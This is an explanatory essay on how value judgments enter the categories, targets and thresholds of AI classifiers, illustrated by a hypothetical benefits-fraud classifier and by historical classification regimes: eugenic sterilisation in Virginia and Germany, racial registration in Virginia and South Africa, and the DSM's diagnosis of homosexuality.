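# Value Judgments in the Categories of AI Classifiers, and the Institutional Harm They Enable

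## What a classifier's categories are and where value judgments enter them

An AI classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. The cases may be people, documents, images or payments, and the classes come from a list that someone drew up beforehand, such as spam or not spam, high or low risk of illness, or suitable or unsuitable for a job. Developers usually build a classifier by machine learning, in which the program finds statistical patterns in examples that already have a class and uses them to sort new cases. Some organisations now skip this step and instead give a general-purpose language model a written description of the classes. Hospitals use classifiers to choose patients for extra care, welfare agencies to choose claims for investigation, and social media companies to choose posts for removal.

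Some classes, such as "circle" and "triangle", have undisputed definitions and need little judgment. Classes such as "good employee", "fraud" or "hateful" are value-laden categories, because nobody can define or apply them without judging what is good, normal, harmful or deserved. Lawyers, sociologists, librarians, philosophers and computer scientists all study these categories. Much of their work concerns organisations that act on a label as if it were a measurement, although part of the label records a decision somebody made long before the case arose.

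### From category to consequence

A classifier starts from a category system, the list of classes into which it may sort cases and the rules for telling them apart. Legislators, managers, professional bodies or software suppliers write this system, often before anyone plans a classifier. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star defined classification in 1999 as a "segmentation of the world", and *Classify*, an online teaching module from Teaching Data Fluencies, quotes them to stress that people decide where the divisions fall. The system leaves out any fact that its categories don't cover. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes an automated system that assessed whether ill people could have a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded none for one applicant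 because the applicant was an amputee.

Someone must then decide what the model will predict. Organisations often want to predict a construct, something nobody can observe directly, such as dangerousness or need for health care. Developers therefore look for a proxy, an observable quantity to use instead. For example, they might use arrests to represent crimes, or the cost of a patient's treatment to represent the patient's need. The recorded quantity or label that the model learns to predict is the target variable.

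The standard definitions of "target variable" and "class labels" come from a 2016 law review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, quoted in Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. The target variable "defines what data miners are looking for", and class labels "divide all possible values of the target variable into mutually exclusive categories". For a spam filter the class labels are "spam" and "not spam", and people roughly agree on which messages belong where. Categories for hiring are harder to agree on, because an employer who wants "good" employees might define them by sales or by punctuality. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, traffic and late trains will make them late more often, and a definition based on punctuality will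 count against them even where they do the rest of the job better. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that there are usually many ways to define "good", "about which reasonable people will disagree".

Each training example also needs a label. Sometimes a database already holds one, because a police officer made an arrest or a clerk entered a debt. Otherwise an annotator, who may be a person or now often a language model, looks at each case and decides which class fits. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), a set of lecture slides, points out that this can be difficult even when the classes are undisputed, since a case may meet some of the criteria for a class and fail others. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health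 care about such decisions. One had worked with a vet on written rules for labelling animal diseases, such as diabetes in dogs. They revised the rules 20 to 30 times, and the data scientist was content to leave 10% of the diseases mislabelled as long as the rules covered the main features.

A trained model usually produces a score, so someone has to set a threshold, the score above which a case goes into the category. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) places this decision after training, among the steps that prepare the model for use. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false positives. In a hospital, the data scientists may choose the threshold with the clinicians who will act on the result.

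The last link is the consequence rule, which sets what the institution does with a case once the classifier has labeled it. Managers or legislators write this rule, and the people who built the model may never see it. Some rules leave the final decision to a staff member, who may still lack the time or skill to do more than "rubber stamp" the computer's suggestion. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes this danger, citing earlier work by Wagner and colleagues.

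The chain is usually less deliberate than this order suggests. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of observing a corporate data science team and follows a project on special financing for car loans. Managers, analysts and data scientists kept renegotiating what the model should predict, and they rarely discussed the ethics of that choice openly. Guerdan and colleagues found similar flexibility. Their fifteen interviewees weighed validity (whether the target captures the thing they wanted to know) against simplicity, cost, ease of prediction and ease of transfer to other sites, and often compromised on validity. Several had fixed limits for predictive performance, and one would not proceed with a project below 0.7 on a common measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another set out to predict heart complications of diabetes, found them hard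 to predict, and switched to kidney function. That project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist would have been stricter in a clinic. The researchers recruited all the interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews show that such trade-offs happen but not how common they are.

### One agency, two meanings of fraud

A hypothetical agency pays benefits to 10,000 people in low-paid work. Of these, 6,000 earn a fixed wage and 4,000 work irregular hours. The agency calculates each payment from an estimate of the coming month's earnings, so it will sometimes overpay claimants whose hours keep changing, even if they have hidden nothing. The agency wants a classifier that finds "fraud", and its staff have two definitions in mind.

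| Definition of "fraud" | Fixed wages (6,000) | Irregular hours (4,000) | All claimants (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overpayment | 180 (3%) | 620 (15.5%) | 800 (8%) |
| Deliberate deceit | 60 (1%) | 40 (1%) | 100 (1%) |

If every act of deceit also led to an overpayment, 700 claimants were overpaid without deceiving anyone. Of these, 120 were on fixed wages and 580 had irregular hours.

Suppose the agency has two classifiers that never make a mistake. The classifier for overpayment flags 800 people, and 620 of them (77.5%) work irregular hours, although such workers are 40% of claimants. The classifier for deceit flags 100 people, of whom 40 work irregular hours, which matches their share of claimants. Each is 100% accurate against its own labels. Testing each against the other's labels doesn't show which is better, because they disagree about 700 people in 10,000, so each scores 93%.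 A perfectly accurate classifier reproduces whichever definition its builders give it, so accuracy figures can't show which definition the agency should have chosen.

Real projects face the same limit, and it is usually harder to notice. Passi and Barocas observe that developers tend to test a model on labels from the same process that produced the training labels. If that process labelled cases wrongly, the test labels are wrong in the same way, and the performance figures don't reveal the error.

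The agency therefore has to argue about its definition on other grounds, starting with what the law means by fraud and what will happen to the people the classifier flags. If the consequence rule is to send a letter with a corrected calculation, the broad definition does little harm beyond labeling people as frauds. If the rule is to stop payments and add a penalty, 700 people who deceived nobody lose income, and most of them work irregular hours.

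The agency's goal also matters. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns against confusing an objection to the target with an objection to the goal. Overpayments are a poor training target for an agency that wants to punish deceit, but a reasonable one for an agency that wants to recover as much money as possible. A critic who dislikes the result in the second case should object to the goal.

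### Three faults that produce the same gap

People often attribute problems with classifiers to "biased data", a phrase Suresh and Guttag consider too broad to help anyone find a solution. At least three different things can be wrong.

The simplest error is a wrong prediction, in which the classifier departs from the agency's own definition, for instance by flagging a claimant whose payments were correct. Staff can count such errors by checking a sample of files, and a better model or fuller records may reduce them.

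Unrepresentative data is a fault in how developers collect examples. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled pictures, of which about 45% come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it were worse at recognising a bridegroom, for example, in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. The obvious remedy is to add pictures from underrepresented places. But even a sample that matches the population exactly may not be enough, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will supply few examples.

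Eliminating a classifier's errors and completing its data do not remove a contestable judgment from its categories. The overpayment classifier above makes no errors and has every claimant in its data, but people can still dispute its use of the word "fraud".

Suresh and Guttag use two imaginary engineers to show why it matters to diagnose the cause of a model's bias. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds many more pictures of women, and the results improve. Her colleague is building a model that predicts whether job candidates are suitable, based on people's ratings of earlier candidates, and it seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds many more women, but nothing changes because the new examples have similar ratings. The remedy depends on why the ratings are low. If the employer has a clear idea of a qualified candidate and the raters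 simply marked women down, fairer annotators could correct the labels. If people disagree about what makes a candidate good, new ratings will only reflect other people's opinions.

All of these look like a gap between groups from outside. An investigator who learned only that the agency flags irregular workers five times as often as others could not tell whether the model predicts badly for them, whether the training files contained too few of them, or whether the definition catches them by design. The law may also treat the cases differently. US rules on disparate impact cover neutral practices that fall harder on a protected group. Barocas and Selbst told the commission that these rules work better for models that are "not good enough" than for models that are "too good", which accurately pick up an existing inequality. An employer can still be liable for choosing a trait that has too little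 to do with the job.

### Institutional harm, by allocation and by description

Institutional harm is a loss of liberty, care, money, speech or standing that an organisation imposes through its ordinary procedures. It does not require ill will from any official. Barocas and Selbst attribute much of today's inequality to what sociologists call "institutional" discrimination, which comes from unconscious bias, entrenched routines and the lasting economic effects of earlier discrimination.

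Classifiers fit easily into bureaucratic routines. The textbook chapter argues that bureaucracies, rather than individuals, usually made the high-stakes decisions that organisations now automate, such as credit and admissions. They followed formal rules, and often had to give reasons and allow appeals. An applicant can point out an error in their credit file to a loan officer, but may have nobody to tell when the process is automated.

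Suresh and Guttag describe two kinds of harm, a distinction they credit to Barocas and colleagues (2017). Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from certain groups, and representational harm occurs when it diminishes an identity. They give the example of a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when someone searches for African American names. If a lender sees the advertisements and turns an applicant down, the harm is allocative. The stereotype does representational harm even if no lender sees the advertisements.

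One label can cause both kinds of harm. When the invented agency stops a claimant's payments, the claimant loses money. The word "fraud" in the file is a separate harm, which may continue if the agency restores the payments but leaves the entry in place. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists a related representational harm, in which a system classifies people automatically and gives them no way to correct the result.

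Descriptions were harming people long before AI, and library catalogues offer a mild example. Adler and Tennis (2013), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Harm in Knowledge Organization Systems*, note that the Library of Congress has a subject heading for "Women accountants" but none for "Male accountants", because the catalogue treats men as the norm. They add that most people who organise knowledge intend no harm.

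Researchers disagree about what counts as representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), which deals with systems that generate language, limits the term to outputs that help entrench a harmful social hierarchy. A false entry in one claimant's file might not meet that definition, even though it plainly damages the claimant's standing. Harm by allocation is easier to count, which may be why more measures exist for it. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) sorted measures of AI systems by the harm they signal and found 198 for allocation and 104 for representation.

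### Value judgments that belong in a category

A value-laden category need not be a bad one. "Unfit for habitation" is a judgment about what tenants should not have to put up with, and without that judgment a housing inspector would have no standard to inspect against. Similarly, the invented agency needs both moral and factual judgment to decide what counts as deliberate deceit, but deliberate deceit is still the better category if the consequence is a penalty.

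Building a classifier can make an organisation's value judgments easier to dispute, because the organisation has to name its target. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang of the rules by which US housing authorities ration assistance. The authorities ranked veterans above households especially burdened by rent, although helping those households seemed closer to the policy's basic purpose. The ranking may have been deliberate, but the authorities rarely gave their reasons, and outsiders could hardly work them out afterwards. If the authorities had used a predictive model, policymakers would have had to agree on an explicit target, which others could have disputed.

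The drawback is that a single target is a poor way to represent several aims. Admissions officers can weigh grades, financial need and an unusual life in the same discussion. In a model that predicts grade averages, need does not count as a reason to admit someone unless the builders include it in the target. Targets that combine several aims soon become unwieldy, and people rarely debate them much.

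## Archives: eugenic and racial categories in law and administration

Governments sorted people into value-laden categories long before anyone could automate the work, and they kept records of it. Statutes and parliamentary debates give the definitions and often the names of the people who wrote them. Commitment papers, trial transcripts and registers show which officials applied a definition, to whom, and what the institution did next. But officials wrote most of these files, so the people they classified often appear only as an official saw them. The files also cannot show what would have happened to someone if the category had never existed.

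### "Feeble-minded", from school test to legal status

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his assistant Theodore Simon devised a set of tasks to identify schoolchildren who needed extra teaching. Each child's result was a "mental age", the age at which an average child can do the same tasks. According to the Eugenics Archive, an online history of eugenics (the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children), Binet's scale had two grades of deficiency. An "idiot" had a mental age of two or younger, and an "imbecile" had a mental age of three to seven.

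Henry Goddard, research director at an institution in Vineland, New Jersey, came across the tests on a tour of Europe in 1908 and translated them. According to the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum's *Henry Herbert Goddard*, he persuaded the American association of doctors in the field to grade patients with them two years later. He also added a grade for the mildest group, those with mental ages of eight to twelve. Psychologists had been calling this group "feeble-minded", but Goddard thought the term imprecise and coined "moron" from a Greek word for foolish.

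Goddard thought the people closest to normal were the most dangerous. "It is the moron type that makes for us our great problem," he wrote in 1912 (quoted in WGBH, *It Took a Eugenicist to Come Up With 'Moron'*, 2014). He reasoned that an "idiot" would leave no line of children like himself. In *Wanted* (1911), Goddard warned the public about the eugenic dangers of adoption, and such fears led agencies to rule out some children for adoption and send them to institutions. His best-known book, *The Kallikak Family* (1912), seemed to prove that intelligence, morality and criminality all ran in families, but other scholars had thoroughly discredited it by 1940 (University of Oregon, *"Feeble-Minded" Children*).

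By 1930 testers had used the scale on more than nine million people, and the consequences had gone far beyond extra teaching. According to WGBH, the label "moron" could get a person deported or sent to an asylum.

In 1916 Virginia's legislators adopted a statutory definition of feeble-mindedness based on the Binet-Simon test. They also required at least two months of observation before a commitment. The legal historian Paul Lombardo gives the fullest account in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (1985), drawing on private letters, board minutes and court files. A 1912 law had already directed the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded to admit women aged 12 to 45 first. The Colony's superintendent, Albert Priddy, sent staff to Goddard for training. In his annual reports he connected hereditary defect with crime, prostitution, drunkenness and "non-producing and shiftless persons".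 He most wanted to sterilise women who could hold a job outside the Colony.

### How the Mallorys became feeble-minded

In September 1916 two Richmond policemen arrested Willie Mallory at home, with eight of her children and two visitors, while her husband George was away working at a sawmill. They accused her of keeping a disorderly house, in practice a brothel. A "commission of feeble-mindedness" then examined her and two of her daughters, Jessie and Nannie.

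Willie Mallory later described the examination under oath. A doctor asked her whether there was salt in the bread, whether she could tie her shoes, and whether a picture on the wall showed a dog or a lady. Then he said, "I can't get that woman in." A probation officer told him to write that she was "unable to control her nerves". The commission declared all three feeble-minded and sent them to the Colony, where Priddy sterilised Willie and Jessie.

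This is one side's testimony in a lawsuit, but Priddy's papers are consistent with it. In his defence he called Willie Mallory "a most troublesome and undesirable citizen" and said she could not lead a clean life. He threatened to have George Mallory arrested for writing to ask for his daughter back.

The family went to court three times. One judge freed the younger children from the charity that had taken them. Another freed Nannie, about fifteen, because the commission had ignored the procedure in the 1916 law, and she left the Colony unsterilised. In the third case, Willie Mallory sued Priddy for $5,000 and lost. Priddy cited the commission's finding as his authority to hold her, and said she had asked for the operation and needed it medically. By a later account, the judge still warned him to stop the operations until the law changed. Priddy went on recommending them, but from then on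 the Colony's minutes give "pelvic disease" as the reason.

### Carrie Buck and the third generation

Priddy now wanted a law that named sterilisation openly. Indiana had passed the first such law in 1907. Aubrey Strode, a former state senator and friend of Priddy's, drafted Virginia's, and the governor signed it in March 1924. It covered inmates of state institutions who were insane, idiotic, imbecile, feeble-minded or epileptic and would probably become parents of "socially inadequate offspring". Strode took the idea of social inadequacy from a model law by Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, a research centre in New York. The statute therefore included an assessment of a family's conduct alongside the medical terms.

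The Colony's board decided to test the act in court before sterilising anyone under it, and picked Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old who had just had a baby, as the test case. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell*. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of Carrie, her mother Emma and her daughter Vivian: "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." John Bell, who had succeeded Priddy after his death, sterilised Carrie that October.

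Even the grade was uncertain. Priddy put Carrie's mental age at nine and Emma's at nearly eight. He first called Carrie a moron of the lowest grade, then corrected this to the middle grade. Stephen Jay Gould's *Carrie Buck's Daughter* (1984) treats Holmes's word "imbecile" as technically right, on the belief that both scores fell in that grade at the time. Lombardo is more convincing here because he had the trial record and Virginia's own table of grades. Both scores fell in the moron grade, and none of the experts who wanted Carrie sterilised had called either woman an imbecile.

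The evidence that Carrie was feeble-minded was thin. Of Strode's eleven witnesses, seven had never met her or would not give an opinion on her mental condition. Laughlin never examined her and based his deposition on notes from Priddy, who accused her of immorality, prostitution and untruthfulness and placed her family in a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class of anti-social whites". One witness who did remember Carrie said she had written notes to boys at school.

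Lombardo found the school's registers. Carrie had reached the sixth grade in five years, and in her second-to-last year a teacher wrote "very good" for her conduct and lessons. Her foster parents had asked to have her committed when she was seven months pregnant. She told Lombardo in 1982 that her foster mother's nephew had raped her.

The case for heredity depended on Vivian, who was seven months old at the trial. A Red Cross social worker had compared her with another baby and found "a look about it that is not quite normal", though she could not say what it was. She also admitted that knowing the mother might have prejudiced her. Vivian attended school for four terms before she died at eight. Gould describes her as an ordinary pupil who got mostly Bs and Cs, made the honour roll once and had to repeat one term.

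Carrie's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, called no witnesses, so none of the school evidence reached the court. He was a boyhood friend of Strode's, and as a director of the Colony he had proposed that the board approve more than two dozen sterilisations. While he was supposed to be opposing the Colony, he appeared with Strode before its board, and the minutes record their advice that the case was in "admirable shape" for the Supreme Court.

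These records vary in strength. Teachers and clerks filled in the registers and minutes at the time, without a later dispute in mind, so they are hard to dismiss. The evidence for the rape is Carrie Buck's own account, given almost sixty years later, although the trial record confirms that her foster father wanted her sent away because she was pregnant. There is little evidence about Emma, and Lombardo does not rule out that she met the definition of a "moron".

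The misdiagnosis was only part of the problem in Carrie Buck's case. Lombardo insists that the surgery would have been no more acceptable for someone who fit the statute's description. Better testing might have spared Buck, but the law would still have contained the phrase "socially inadequate offspring."

Virginia's institutions sterilised more than 8,300 people under the act between 1927 and 1972, and the national total was about 60,000. Carrie's sister Doris was among those sterilised in Virginia. Staff told her the operation was for appendicitis, and she learned the truth only in old age. Carrie told a radio reporter in 1980, "I wanted to have children," in an interview quoted in WFAE's *Emma, Carrie, Vivian*.

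### Germany's list of conditions

Germany's government issued its own sterilisation law on 14 July 1933. The translation in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Laws* (1933) lists eight conditions: congenital feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, manic depression, epilepsy, Huntington's chorea, hereditary blindness, hereditary deafness and serious inheritable malformations. A doctor can usually tell whether a person is blind, whatever the cause, but diagnosing feeble-mindedness called for the kind of judgment that had sent the Mallorys to the Colony.

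The law openly made conduct a ground for sterilisation in one separate clause, which covered chronic alcoholism. The drafters did not include alcoholism among the hereditary diseases, so the law allowed the state to sterilise someone for a habit without claiming that the habit was inherited.

At Carrie Buck's trial, Strode had at least tried to show that a defect had passed through three generations. The German drafters settled much of that question in the law itself, which states, in the version printed by German History in Documents and Images as *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933), that anyone with a listed condition "is considered hereditarily diseased under this law". Special courts of lawyers and doctors loyal to the regime reviewed individual cases. They ordered about 400,000 sterilisations by the end of the war, although the regime largely suspended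 the programme in 1939. That figure is better to use than the "millions" Lombardo mentions in passing, because he was not writing about Germany.

American eugenicists closely followed Germany's sterilization law. *Eugenical Sterilization in Germany* (1933), in Eugenical News, printed a full translation of the law from a German text supplied by the consul general in New York. Lombardo traces both the German law and Virginia's to Laughlin's model statute.

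### Blood and reputation in Virginia

On 20 March 1924, Virginia enacted both a sterilisation law and a system of racial registration. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to preserve racial integrity* (1924) provided for a form on which people stated their "racial composition" as Caucasian, Negro, Mongolian, American Indian, Asiatic Indian, Malay or a mixture. A false entry could bring a year in prison. White people could marry only other white people, and clerks had to refuse a marriage licence if they doubted an applicant's claim to be white.

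The act defined a white person as someone with "no trace whatsoever" of any blood other than Caucasian. It made one exception, for people whose only other ancestry was American Indian and amounted to one-sixteenth or less. Many prominent white families claimed descent from Pocahontas, and the exception allowed them to remain legally white.

Legislators had moved this threshold before, changing the legal race of people whose ancestry stayed the same. Virginia Places' *The "One-Drop" Rule and Racial Identification By Whites, Blacks, and Native Americans* gives the earlier limits. One-quarter Black ancestry made a person "colored" in 1887, and one-sixteenth did so from 1910. The 1910 change therefore reclassified someone with a single Black great-grandparent, or one-eighth Black ancestry, as "colored." Someone with one Black ancestor five generations back, or one thirty-second, fell below both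 limits but could not count as white in 1924.

No physical test could detect a "trace", so the state searched its records for one. Walter Plecker, the registrar of vital statistics, had campaigned for the law and now enforced it. The Virginia Department of Health's *Instructions on Preserving Racial Integrity* (1924) told local registrars that they "must be sure" of anyone who registered as white. In *The New Virginia Law to Preserve Racial Integrity*, a bulletin from the same month, Plecker wrote that he hoped to index the state's birth and death records from 1853 to 1896 as a means of "establishing color". A county clerk's old note about a person's race could now determine whether the state classified that person's grandchildren as white.

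Plecker also maintained that every Virginia-born Indian had some Black ancestry, which would have meant the exception protected almost nobody but the white families. According to the National Park Service's *The Racial Integrity Act, 1924*, his office circulated lists of suspect surnames, and officials changed "Indian" to "colored" on older birth certificates. The act made registration voluntary, but people needed it to marry or enrol in school. Seven Virginia tribes now have federal recognition. Their members have often struggled to prove an unbroken line of descent because the records no longer list their ancestors as Indian.

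In 1925 a clerk in Rockbridge County refused Atha Sorrells a licence to marry a white man, and she sued. The Library of Virginia, which holds the file, describes evidence that included a family tree, land warrants, military service in the War of 1812 and an 1876 ruling that one of her ancestors was white. Although the statute defined race only by blood, much of the evidence was about reputation. Witnesses answered questions about which churches and schools her family had attended, whom they had married and what the neighbours thought they were. Plecker testified against her, but the judge ruled in her favour, finding that her non-white ancestry was Indian and small enough for the exception.

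### Race as common sense in South Africa

Under early South African laws, the same person could be "Coloured" (the official term for people of mixed ancestry) for employment and "native" for marriage. The Population Registration Act of 1950, a foundation of apartheid, gave every citizen a single racial class and made reputation the official test for assigning it. That class governed where people could live, work and study, and whom they could marry.

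Drawing on the parliamentary debates, the historian Posel shows in *What's in a name?* that some members wanted a biological definition of race but the government rejected it. Officials thought determining race precisely would waste time and money, and the minister in charge preferred "the judgement of society". The act defined a white person as one who "in appearance is, or who is generally accepted as, a white person". Officials were to judge appearance by considering habits, education, speech and demeanour. Posel argues that the vagueness made the act more effective because it gave ordinary white prejudice the force of law.

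The census-takers of 1951 made the first racial classifications. The ruling party had hired them as a reward for loyalty, and many were poorly educated and otherwise unemployed. They sent each form, with a photograph, to the director of the census, who usually accepted their classification. Later classifiers used their own methods, including one magistrate who relied on the skin of the inner arm.

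*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) collects accounts of many of these practices from newspapers, memoirs and the yearbooks of the South African Institute of Race Relations. Officials put a pencil in a person's hair to see whether it would stay there, and they felt earlobes on the theory that "natives" had softer ones. They also asked people whether they ate porridge and whether they slept in a bed or on the floor, and they spent about twelve minutes on an average case.

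People could object to their classification before local boards. The average wait was fourteen months, during which a child might be unable to go to any school, since attending a Coloured one could count as proof of being Coloured. Bowker and Star report about 100,000 applications for reclassification, few of them successful, but Posel calls appeals to the board "remarkably few". She may be counting only formal appeals, but the scale of resistance remains unclear.

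The official figures for 1968 are small but revealing.

| Reclassification in 1968 | People | At their own request |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured to White | 91 | 91 |
| Bantu (African) to Coloured | 136 | 136 |
| White to Coloured | 9 | 1 |
| Coloured to Bantu (African) | 29 | 3 |

All 227 people who moved to a class with more rights had requested the change, but 34 of the 38 who moved to a class with fewer rights had not.

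Those who could afford it went on to the Supreme Court, where the boards often lost. Erasmus's *Negotiating racial boundaries* analysed the 38 published appeals between 1956 and 1974 whose outcome depended on a person's race. Individuals won 24 of the 33 appeals they brought, and the government won one of its five.

Judges disagreed about what the register recorded. One held that a "native" was someone with a preponderance of native blood, while another required full descent. A third asked whether a preponderance meant two-thirds, three-quarters or seven-eighths. The board had drawn up nine conditions for being white, including forsaking any relatives who were not "unquestionably white", but judges refused to treat failure on one condition as decisive. In 1967 a court threw out the definitions of the Coloured subgroups because a person could belong to two at once.

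Erasmus's cases show that a board and a judge could assign the same person different races on much the same facts. The cases are mainly precedents, and the people in them had the money and stamina to get that far, so we can't use them to estimate how often the boards were wrong overall.

Parliament responded by changing the rules, often retrospectively. From 1969 the person being classified had to prove their race beyond reasonable doubt. By then, according to *The Book of Life* (2014), a study of the population register, officials had largely stopped asking which race a person's community accepted them as, and instead derived it from the parents' paperwork. Guesses made by census-takers in 1951 could therefore determine how children born years later were classified.

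### Was the category only a pretext?

A sceptic could argue that these categories were pretexts for political aims. Virginia's officials wanted to control poor women and South Africa's wanted white rule, and if one category had failed them, they would have used another. Much in the records supports this view. Priddy was sterilising patients before any law mentioned sterilisation, and he changed his stated reason once a court objected. The probation officer supplied the words that got Willie Mallory admitted. Gould concludes that Carrie Buck's case "never was about mental deficiency" and was always about sexual morality. The historian Sherman (1988) points out in *The Last Stand* that segregation and disfranchisement had already secured white supremacy in Virginia by the time the campaigners for racial integrity declared race a biological problem.

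When one person suffered and another in the same position did not, the label often made the difference. Motives don't explain such differences, though the sceptic is probably right about what the motives were. Jessie and Nannie Mallory had the same parents and the same superintendent. Jessie was sterilized, while Nannie went home because a judge found that the commission had not classified her lawfully. Nannie was also younger, and nobody knows whether Priddy would have operated on her. Atha Sorrells could marry once a judge classified her ancestors as Indian.

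Bowker and Star give three sharper examples from South Africa. In one family, officials classed one twin as Coloured and the other as African. Ronnie van der Walt, a well-known boxer, had lived as a white man until he was 29. On the eve of a big match, a board declared him Coloured, though neither he nor the politics had changed that week. Officials changed the jazz musician Vic Wilkinson's racial classification five times, and the last change allowed him to live legally with his wife and children.

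Governments also acted as if the wording mattered. When neighbours in Durban swore that David Wong, born in China to Chinese parents, was generally accepted as white, he received a white identity card. Parliament then amended the act, which the government would have had little reason to pursue if it thought the definition had no practical effect. Likewise, the Virginia Colony's board put off operations under the new act for three years while the courts considered it. Within a year of *Buck v. Bell*, Bell was asking for money to pay a surgeon.

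Cases like these come closest to a fair comparison, because the regime stays the same and only the label changes. But they were recorded because they were strange enough for a newspaper or a law report, so they are poor evidence of how often a label changed the outcome. They also can't show what South Africa would have been like under white rule without the register. The years before 1950 suggest part of the answer. Segregation was already harsh, but its definitions were inconsistent and some people escaped them, which the register was meant to stop. Bowker and Star cite an estimate that 50,000 people disappeared from the Coloured population rolls between 1911 and 1921, many of them presumably into white society.

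Sandra Laing had white parents and darker skin. When she was ten, her school expelled her and officials reclassified her as Coloured, which meant she could legally keep living at home only as a registered servant. Her parents fought the decision, and after two years she was officially white again, but the parents of white pupils still did not want her in class. Years later, she was living with a Black man, which the law forbade white women to do, and she applied to be reclassified as Coloured again.

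## Medical records and professional disputes: diagnoses used to confine, exclude or refuse

Virginia's legislators took the term "feeble-minded" from doctors and psychologists and wrote it into the state's statutes. A profession that defines a diagnosis can also dispute it in its journals and drop it. Patient charts, old diagnostic manuals and position papers often show which part of a definition contained a judgment about conduct. Charts are weaker evidence of how ill a patient was, because the doctor who made the diagnosis usually also chose which behaviour to record.

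### Homosexuality and the test of distress

Psychiatrists in the United States diagnose from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes. The first edition (1952) classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and DSM-II (1968) classed it as a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, traces both entries to the influence of psychoanalysts who held that heterosexuality was the only biological norm. The DSM-II category covered people with sexual interests "directed primarily toward objects other than people of the opposite sex". That criterion contained the value judgment. It didn't require suffering, so a patient could not avoid the diagnosis by showing that he was content and doing well.

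Psychiatrists had based their views of homosexuality largely on patients and, in some cases, prisoners. Alfred Kinsey surveyed thousands of people who were not psychiatric patients and found homosexuality far more common than psychiatrists believed, although Drescher puts the true share at 1% to 4%, not the 10% associated with Kinsey. Clellan Ford and Frank Beach found homosexuality across many cultures and in other animals. Neither finding settles whether it is an illness, since illnesses can also be common and occur in animals. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker addressed that question more directly. She compared psychological test results from 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. The sample was small, but it was enough to undermine the belief that all gay men were severely disturbed.

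Most psychiatrists ignored this research until gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971 and won places on its panels. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer spoke in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because saying publicly that he was gay could have damaged his career.

The American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973) gives in full the case for dropping homosexuality as a diagnosis, written by Robert Spitzer, a member of the association's task force on diagnostic terms. He proposed that a disorder must regularly cause distress or come with some general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people had neither. If falling short of what society considers optimal were enough for a diagnosis, he argued, psychiatrists would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism and male chauvinism. He added that dropping the diagnosis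 did not mean calling homosexuality "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality.

The APA's trustees accepted the proposal in December 1973. Accounts differ on how it reached them. Drescher writes that the nomenclature committee agreed with Spitzer. *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* (Zachar and Kendler, 2012) reports that Spitzer expected the committee to refuse and won the support of three others instead.

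Opponents, many of them psychoanalysts, collected 234 signatures and forced a vote of the whole membership in 1974. The APA Foundation's *APA Official Ballot for Amendments Referendum* gives the result as 5,854 for the trustees, 3,810 against and 367 abstentions, which is 58% in favour. *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness* (Kihss, 1974) reported 17,910 eligible voters, so turnout was 56%, not the 25% that the losing side later claimed. They had better grounds for complaining about a letter in which the association's leaders urged members to back the trustees. A gay rights group had conceived and paid for the letter, which did not mention the group.

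The trustees replaced the diagnosis with Spitzer's "sexual orientation disturbance", which still covered gay people who were unhappy about their orientation. A similar category followed in 1980 and lasted until 1987. By then, critics were asking whether short people who were unhappy about their height also had a disorder.

### Exclusions that outlasted the diagnosis

Time's *An Instant Cure* reported that gay people felt others had long used the stigma of mental disorder to deny them fair housing, jobs, custody of children and immigration rights. The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights* (1973) declared that homosexuality implied no impairment in judgment or reliability, and that gay people should not have to prove their competence any more than anyone else. But some exclusions had never depended on the association's diagnostic manual. Federal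 agencies could refuse to employ gay people until 1975, and the GAO, the federal audit office, traces the removal of gay employees as security risks in the early 1950s to a rule on "sexual perversion".

A 1952 immigration act used medical language to bar foreigners "afflicted with psychopathic personality". The Public Health Service had advised Congress that this phrase would cover homosexuals. If a government doctor concluded that an applicant was gay, the doctor issued a certificate, which *Hill v. United States Immigration and Naturalization Service* describes as the evidence officers used to exclude people.

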